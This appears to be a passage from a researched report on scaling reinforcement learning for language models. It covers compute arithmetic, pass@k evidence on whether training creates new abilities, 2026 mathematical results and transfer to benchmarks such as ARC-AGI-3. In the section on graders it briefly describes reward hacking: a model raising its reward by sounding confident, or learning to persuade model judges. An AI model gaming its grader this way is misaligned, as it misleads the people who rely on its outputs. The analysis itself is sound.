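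To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Matching one of those steps with reinforcement learning would therefore take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. This estimate is the weakest part of the argument because it combines two rough conversion rates, and one of the studies behind the training-to-inference rate was about board games.

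Returns this poor could still have produced the rapid progress since o1, according to Ord, because reinforcement learning started from a very low base, so companies could multiply its compute many times without noticeably raising the total cost of training. The table shows the calculation for a fixed amount of pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Cost of the last tenfold step |
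|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times the previous total |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds little to the total cost at the top of the table but multiplies it almost tenfold at the bottom. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost, and that another millionfold increase would be impossible for the foreseeable future. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning, after which gains of this kind would no longer be cheap.

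Companies would then have to rely on inference compute. They pay for training once, however many people use the model, but they pay for long reasoning with every answer. Ord found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, outperformed the model it probably came from mostly because its reasoning chains were about 30 times as long.

### How little one attempt teaches

Ord has also offered a reason for the poor returns, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. Late in training, when it can already predict most of the text, the next token still carries about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, the whole attempt yields at most one bit. If p is the model's chance of success, the information in the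 result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person an hour or more can require a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than in pretraining. This maximum falls further as companies train on longer tasks.

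But a model can improve with little information from rewards. Cheng and colleagues trained their models for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. Those attempts, about 1.6 million in total, could have yielded at most 1.6 million bits, or roughly 200 kilobytes, which was enough to raise the models' scores on mathematics tests. If training mostly shifts a model toward strategies it can already carry out, as in their theory, it doesn't need much information because it only has to select among strategies learned in pretraining.

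Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that developers can give partial credit for partial success, and that much of the information in ordinary web text is nearly worthless. The bit counts are a good reason to expect that training on long tasks will take a lot of compute, but they do not determine how much a model improves.

### Objections to Ord's figures

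Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agrees that inference compute often looks like the more efficient way to get a higher score, and that harder tasks tend to need more tokens. It objects that his figure of 10,000 comes from slopes read off a few points in charts with little detail, and that better methods can change those slopes. On comparable tests, Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as an older recipe. Doubling the slope would reduce the tenfold increases needed from four to two, which would lower Ord's estimate from 10,000 times the compute to 100 times.

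The objection gives strong reason to doubt the number but less reason to doubt the conclusion. Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI, and a training recipe that improves performance faster may also level off sooner. But OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the budget, so the charts for o1 and o3 probably show an early, inefficient version of the method.

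Other research has found ways to get more from the same compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a rule for dividing up a training budget. The researchers fitted the rule to small runs on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, then used it to plan a run on a 14-billion-parameter model with four times the compute of the largest small run. On a mix of mathematics and coding, the planned run scored 4.0 points higher than a run that divided its budget as in pretraining, and 8.4 points higher than one that divided it naively. The improvement was equivalent to using 1.4 to 1.7 times the compute. Such gains are useful but small compared with the factors of 100 and 1,000,000 in Ord's argument, so a company would need many of them.

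OpenAI's charts may also understate what reinforcement learning can do because of the pretrained model used. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, the charts isolate the effect of training after pretraining, which helps Ord's comparison. But Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining improve faster under reinforcement learning, so the slope measured on GPT-4o may not hold for later models with more pretraining.

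A further objection is that companies don't have to keep paying for long reasoning. A developer can have an expensive model reason at length, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train another model to imitate them. The second model learns from every token of a correct solution, instead of getting only one bit of information per attempt. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then used less than 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as Meta had used to pretrain the original model. Nvidia's model scored comparably to R1 and o1. The method is better at making existing abilities cheaper to use than at creating new ones, because a problem that no model can solve yields no solutions to imitate.

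Once a model can do a task, the cost of doing it falls fast. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that small models trained by imitation do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in use, so the real savings may be smaller.

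Reinforcement learning can shorten a model's reasoning. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning during this training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again.

The part of Ord's argument that still holds is mostly arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on how steeply performance rises with compute. Reinforcement learning started from a low base, so companies could multiply its compute many times while adding little to the total. Once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies its total compute by more than five. Further progress from reinforcement learning then has to come from larger budgets, better methods or better pretrained models. The arithmetic doesn't show that progress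 from these sources will be too slow.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

Josh You pointed out the same limit six months before Ord, in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025). He noted that OpenAI had increased its compute for reasoning training about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart, and argued that at that pace it would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

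The forecast required a guess at how much further reinforcement learning compute could grow before it matched the largest training runs. It used DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline because the model performed about as well as o1 and Epoch AI had estimated its reinforcement learning compute at around 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as much. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that scale in 7 to 11 months.

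Josh You also listed ways the forecast could fail. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of compute, or experiments might use up the budget. Alternatively, better data and algorithms might be responsible for most of the improvement so far, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly even after compute growth slowed.

The compute part of the forecast was probably right, at least for some companies. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, two months after the forecast, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Cursor later reported that its coding model Composer 1.5 used more compute after pretraining than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to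 Digital Applied (2026). This is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because Composer 1.5 was built specifically for coding.

Overall compute has continued to grow at about the rate You expected. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. This covers all uses, including serving customers, so training may have grown faster or slower. Once reinforcement learning makes up half of training, a company whose compute grows at that rate cannot increase it tenfold every few months for long.

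Compute cannot keep growing fourfold a year indefinitely either. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for now their compute can grow faster than the total as they take a larger share. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it after roughly three years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production as their share rises, which could make models improve more slowly.

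The slowdown in capabilities that You considered possible had not appeared by November 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster after GPT-5 than in the year before it. This may be because reinforcement learning compute mattered less than improvements in methods, training tasks and pretraining, as You had said was possible, or because companies found more compute for reinforcement learning than outsiders assumed. The record since 2025 is evidence against the view that progress is about to stop when reinforcement learning and pretraining budgets converge. It does not refute Ord, who expected one or two more jumps first.

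### What companies do not publish

None of the leading companies regularly reports how much compute it spends on each stage of training. Even OpenAI's tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3 is partly inferred, because OpenAI's chart did not specify whether its compute axis covered reasoning training or all training. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25% on AIME, which a model with so little total training could not have done.

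Estimates differ even for DeepSeek, which has published more than most developers. Khatri and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, while Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is about 20%. The two estimates cover different versions of the model and use different units. To convert between computing operations and costs, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses between 5% and 20% of a GPU's theoretical speed, so the same number of operations could cost four times as much at the low end of that range as at the high end.

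It is also hard to tell how much of a model's improvement comes from reinforcement learning compute. Developers often train a model on worked solutions from another model before starting reinforcement learning, and that stage can account for much of the improvement. They may also run many experiments to find good problems and reward rules, and the compute for the final run doesn't include what those experiments used. A company can choose which training curves to publish, and has little reason to show one that leveled off early.

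To measure how much reinforcement learning improves performance, a researcher would train copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test every copy with the same number of tokens per answer. People inside AI companies could do this, but outsiders usually have only the finished models, which can differ from their predecessors in pretraining, data, methods and length of reasoning all at once.

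## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches a model nothing new, and only makes it more reliable at finding solutions that its earlier version, the base model, could already produce. Most published experiments on small models partly support this view. Training made a single attempt much more likely to succeed, but a base model given hundreds of attempts often solved at least as many problems as the trained one. There are exceptions, and what a base model "could already produce" is a looser limit than it sounds.

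If the claim is true, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Suppose a base model can solve 70% of a set of problems at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning could at best raise its score on the first attempt to 70%, and further progress would need a better base model. That would be a serious problem if progress in pretraining also slowed. But the claim doesn't imply any particular limit, and the limit could be above human level.

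### One attempt and many

Researchers test the claim with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table compares a model that solves each problem in 10% of attempts with one that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

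| Attempts (k) | Solves everything 10% of the time | Always solves 60%, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 60% |

With one attempt per problem, the reliable model solves six times as many problems as the other model, but with nine or more attempts it solves fewer. According to the claim, reinforcement learning makes a model more like the reliable one.

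Since k attempts alone give a noisy estimate, researchers usually collect a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A high pass@k has practical value only if something, such as a code test, can pick out the correct attempt.

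### Where the base models caught up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Models had up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on others, including the 2024 AIME. The trained models scored higher when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

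They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not practiced.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps of training more than doubled the model's score with one attempt per problem and hardly changed its score with 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by about 3 points and lowered the 256-attempt score by more than 4. Even so, if the base model's 69.1% was the ceiling, training had raised the one-attempt score less than a third of the way to it. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

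The starting models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. On the 30 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and missed four that the starting model had solved.

By contrast, a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions clearly beat its base model at both small and large k, so the network's small size was not the obstacle. But imitation requires a stronger model to learn from, which the world's most capable model does not have.

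*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, based on 29 school mathematics problems that the model got right only after training. When the base model sampled answers at random, it solved 23.5% of them on one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain came from learning the expected answer format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. Easy problems like these favor the claim that reinforcement learning mainly draws on existing abilities, because a base model is likely to have some chance of solving each one.

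### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and with enough attempts this becomes likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Models' guesses aren't purely random, but they could still inflate pass@k.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

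Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions by having another language model judge the reasoning. On AIME, a 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version by the usual measure, which counts only whether the answer is right. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024, on both the 2024 and 2025 tests. Its lead was especially clear on the 2025 test, whose problems the base model could not have memorized because they came out after its training. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

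Their explanation is that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than unsound reasoning. Rewarding a model only for correct answers therefore strengthens sound reasoning on average, though it also strengthens bad habits that happen to give the right answer.

The stricter measure relies on an 8-billion-parameter judge model that makes mistakes, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its judgments by hand. Lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' success on AIME, but they cannot explain all of it, because base models also caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and luck hardly helps.

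### Longer and broader training

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had another objection to the findings of Yue and colleagues. The Decoder reported that he considered two narrow sets of mathematics problems good for controlled comparisons but not for finding the limits of reinforcement learning. His objection applies to many of the mathematics models they tested, but not to all their models. In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues said the result also held for Magistral Medium, a much stronger model from the French company Mistral. They limited their conclusion to current methods in the open-source community and listed more varied tasks, larger models and better exploration as ways past the limit.

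Nvidia researchers tried longer training in a project called ProRL. They suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin, according to Wen and colleagues. The Nvidia team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, took steps to keep its attempts varied, and reported that it could then solve problems the starting model could not.

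In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave ProRL's models many more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. Across 3,404 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

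Chance affects these counts. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 8,192 times in a row. But if chance were the only cause, gains and losses should have been about equal.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a planning task called BoxNet, the trained model kept its lead through the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues plotted.

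ProRL's starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so some of what that "base" model could do may have come from R1's own reinforcement learning. ProRL therefore does not cleanly separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning.

Longer training does not always help either. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model with a different recipe for 300 steps, and the model's pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two harder tests, the score rose partway through training but ended lower than it began. ProRL's lasting gains on a few tasks are evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice, but ProRL's recipe and choice of tasks may have mattered as much as the length of training.

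### When coverage grows

A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves within a given number of attempts. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can expand or shrink coverage. They compared the Qwen model from their scaling experiments with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the same mathematics problems. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose while the share solved within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) fell. On BoxNet, where the Qwen base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On the 2025 AIME, coverage grew for one model and shrank for the other. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of its coverage change on a programming test.

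They also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question from each version. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For instance, one programming question asked where two patterns occurred close together in a text. The base model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster.

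This looks like a new ability, but 16 answers are too few to establish that. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

Cheng and colleagues then proved that, in a simplified model, training can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often a network chooses its existing strategies. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%, though the network has learned no new strategy. If training lowers the chance by the same factor, the problem seems to become unsolvable. Coverage measures which problems a network can solve with a given amount of computation, so a change in coverage does not show whether training created or destroyed a strategy.

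The same theory covers transfer, meaning changes in performance on tasks the model did not practice. Training strengthens strategies that work on the practice problems, and the model then favors them on tasks it treats as similar. Performance improves if those strategies are valid there and drops if they displace the ones the task needs. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other areas one improved while the other got worse. A gain outside mathematics can come from reusing an old strategy, so it does not by itself show that the model learned a new one.

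Chess allows a more controlled test, because researchers can choose which games a model sees in pretraining. Shen and colleagues also kept the board positions in their test puzzles out of the training data. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Except in the smallest model, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) hardly rose and sometimes fell slightly.

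A move with a 5% chance has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the earlier model could have produced even some of the moves discovered in training. The models had already learned chess from human games, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning does with unfamiliar chess positions, but not what it would do with a task entirely absent from pretraining.

### How rare successes become abilities

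The claim that a base model "could already produce" a solution is almost always literally true. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, including every correct proof short enough for it to write. It is more useful to ask how rare the solution is. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

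On long tasks, higher reliability can turn a negligible chance of success into a practical ability. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises its reliability per step to 99%, it will succeed 61% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a job it couldn't have done before in any realistic number of attempts. Most of the experiments above may understate this effect because they use competition questions, which are much shorter than a research project or a large piece of software.

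Reinforcement learning still needs occasional successes to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1 in 600 groups of 16 attempts will include a success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limitation. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty.

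Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so reinforcement learning alone did not produce the gain. But the amount of outside information was small, and human experts could supply similar solutions to the leading models.

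Pretraining therefore limits which problems a model can start learning from. That set can grow during training, because success on easier problems can enable the model to learn from harder ones. How far this can go depends on whether developers can find enough problems of intermediate difficulty, and experiments with a few hundred training steps provide little evidence about that.

### The mathematical results of 2026

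Recent mathematics is a much harder test than AIME. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

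These results show that AI systems can do more than repeat solutions from their training text, since nobody had written these solutions down. They are less decisive about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because a base model can already combine the thousands of techniques it learned in pretraining in ways that no person has tried. The base model could have written a proof that is new to mathematics once in a very large number of attempts.

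Brute force probably does not explain how an AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao noted in July 2026 that the counterexample was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a blind search. But sampling from a base model is not blind either, because pretraining makes sensible steps much more probable than random ones.

The systems behind these proofs also differ from a base model in ways other than reinforcement learning. They can reason at length and make many attempts, and in some cases people helped. When a program can check proofs, a system needs only one success among many failures. Pass@k measures this kind of success, and base models do comparatively well on it. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a company would have to give the base version of the same model the same tools, proof checker and compute, and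 see whether it found the proof. If the base model had a one-in-a-billion chance on each attempt, the comparison would take too much compute to run, and for practical purposes the ability would be new.

The results also weaken the claim as an argument for an early ceiling. If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, then the base models behind these systems already had some small chance of finding the ideas that settled these problems. Any ceiling that pretraining sets in mathematics is therefore high enough to include results that human mathematicians had failed to find for decades or longer.

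## Whether skill on checkable tasks extends to general ability

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof and a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times. Much human work lacks one or both of these advantages, so skeptics argue that success in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to performance on other work. Optimists expect broader skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, to carry over. Evidence from 2026 favors the optimists on short, unfamiliar tasks with fixed rules, but is much more mixed on ordinary professional work.

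### The skeptical argument

Most skeptics rely on some version of this argument:

1. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result and a model can repeat the attempt cheaply.
2. Much human work does not meet these conditions.
3. Skill gained on tasks that do meet them does not carry over far enough to the rest.
4. So current methods need a further idea to reach human level.

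Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Pretraining taught models to summarize contracts and draft letters without any automatic check of the results, and long reasoning and tools may close more of the gap. A skeptic also has to argue that these methods will not be enough.

### Checking and repeating

People usually state the first premise in terms of checking alone. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that being able to repeat a task matters as much as being able to check it. His example is computer use, which means clicking and typing in ordinary applications. It is easy to check whether an order went through, yet in June 2026 Patel found that models were improving much more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same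 broken program to repair, but can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, so this example alone does not prove his claim.

| Task | Can anyone check the result? | Can a model repeat it thousands of times? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a program | Yes, with tests | Yes, in identical copies |
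| Order from an online shop | Yes | Only in a copy of the site |
| Write a moving short story | Only by judgment | Yes |
| Win a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Build a rocket company | Yes, after many years | No |

Repetition matters in training because it helps show what worked. DeepSeek's method, for instance, compares 16 attempts at the same question. A lawyer who wins a trial can't rerun it with a different opening statement to see what made the difference. People still learn from such experience, but Patel estimates that models learn from training examples about a millionth as efficiently as people do.

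Developers can get around the problem by building copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail. Patel thought this took too much labor on a large scale, but expected fast progress once models could write faithful copies themselves. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, describes the main design choice as which parts of a complex system to simulate fully and which to replace with a simple stand-in.

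These training environments also vary in quality. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, reports that many researchers consider much of what they buy from suppliers very poor, although the leading companies still find it worth the money. Lambert thinks many of the faults are clearly fixable, so there may be easy gains left.

Copies help less when success depends on how people react. A developer could simulate a trial with a jury of language models, but a model trained that way might mostly learn to persuade language models.

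### Graders for work without fixed answers

When no program can check the work, a second model can grade it, for example against a list of requirements. For *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, chrisbarber (2025) asked 13 people in the field how far reasoning skill would spread. Ross Taylor, who had led work on reasoning at Meta AI, expected general reasoning to come fairly quickly if models became good at checking answers in every field. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, thought the important question was how cheaply developers could set up a grader for each new field.

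A grader can be useful for training without being very accurate. Suppose it passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and a model produces a good answer 5% of the time. The grader passes 14% of all answers, and only about a third of those are good. But a good answer still gets an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, so over many attempts training favors good answers, although random grading errors slow the learning.

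Consistent errors do more damage. If the grader passes most bad answers written in a confident tone, the model can raise its reward by sounding confident. DeepSeek's developers kept such training short for this reason. Adding graders helps only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three independent graders, each right 90% of the time, is right about 97% of the time, but three graders that all pass bad answers written in a confident tone are no better than one. Taylor expected that spending longer on checking would make it more accurate, but asked how anyone would check the checkers. He tentatively suggested having many agents review one another's work, as researchers do.

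Graders are most promising for work that is easier to judge than to do, such as a legal brief. They are less useful for a business strategy, whose flaws may take years to appear. Graders allow reinforcement learning to be used on more kinds of work, so the dispute is mainly about whether skill carries over to the work where it still can't be used.

### The bet on many environments

According to Patel, the leading companies train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, hoping that the models learn to keep making progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. On this view, such a model could then pick up the details of an unfamiliar job while doing it.

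When critics complain that models learn inefficiently, optimists reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a session. Optimists also have a good precedent in translation, summarization and question answering, which researchers treated as separate problems, each with its own methods, until large language models trained with enough compute handled them all.

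In January 2025, when reasoning models were new, Finbarr Timbers, formerly of DeepMind, told chrisbarber that there was no evidence of general transfer, but that it seemed extremely plausible. Timbers also saw no reason for reasoning models to level off around the level of the best human experts. Branwen expected less transfer the more developers concentrated on a few fields such as coding, because the models would become extremely specialized, which is a reason to try many environments.

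By September 2026 some researchers thought they were seeing skill on checkable tasks transfer to general ability. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, interviewed three of them: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. The discussion's subtitle, "We're nowhere near the ceiling," comes from a remark made during it.

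Patel asked Millidge and O'Neill what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a test or training environment, but never overcome the gap between those settings and the real world. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice. O'Neill thought the answer depended on how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

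Schulman described a cycle in which people declare each new model to be AGI, use it for a month and then start to find it dumb. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but its weakest points, such as poor judgment or an inability to check its own work, limit what it can do. Schulman said the cycle might repeat more times than people expect. This would delay human-level AI, but it would not require a new method if each round removed some of the weaknesses.

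Other optimists are more definite. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, holds that AGI requires no further breakthroughs, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether they agreed.

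People who expect AGI soon are not always confident that current methods are enough. By October 2026 Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years, though he had earlier said it might need breakthroughs such as continual learning. Someone can hold both views if they expect researchers, or AI systems themselves, to find the missing ideas soon. In January 2026 Dario Amodei forecast that AI would reach Nobel-quality research in only two years, which leaves less time for new ideas.

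### Unfamiliar games

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with how many people take, so a model that tries everything scores poorly.

Early results on ARC-AGI-3 favored the skeptics. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models sometimes understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole, and they abandoned correct ideas or kept wrong ones. In July, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributed to better reasoning.

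ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two harnesses, the software used to run the model. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

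In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among the people who completed each level, out of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. Astra's result is good evidence that a model can learn quickly within a session even though its training was very inefficient.

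ARC Prize's *Results* also show that transfer can be uneven. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, consists of visual puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few examples.

| Model and month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
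| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 95.8% | 100% |

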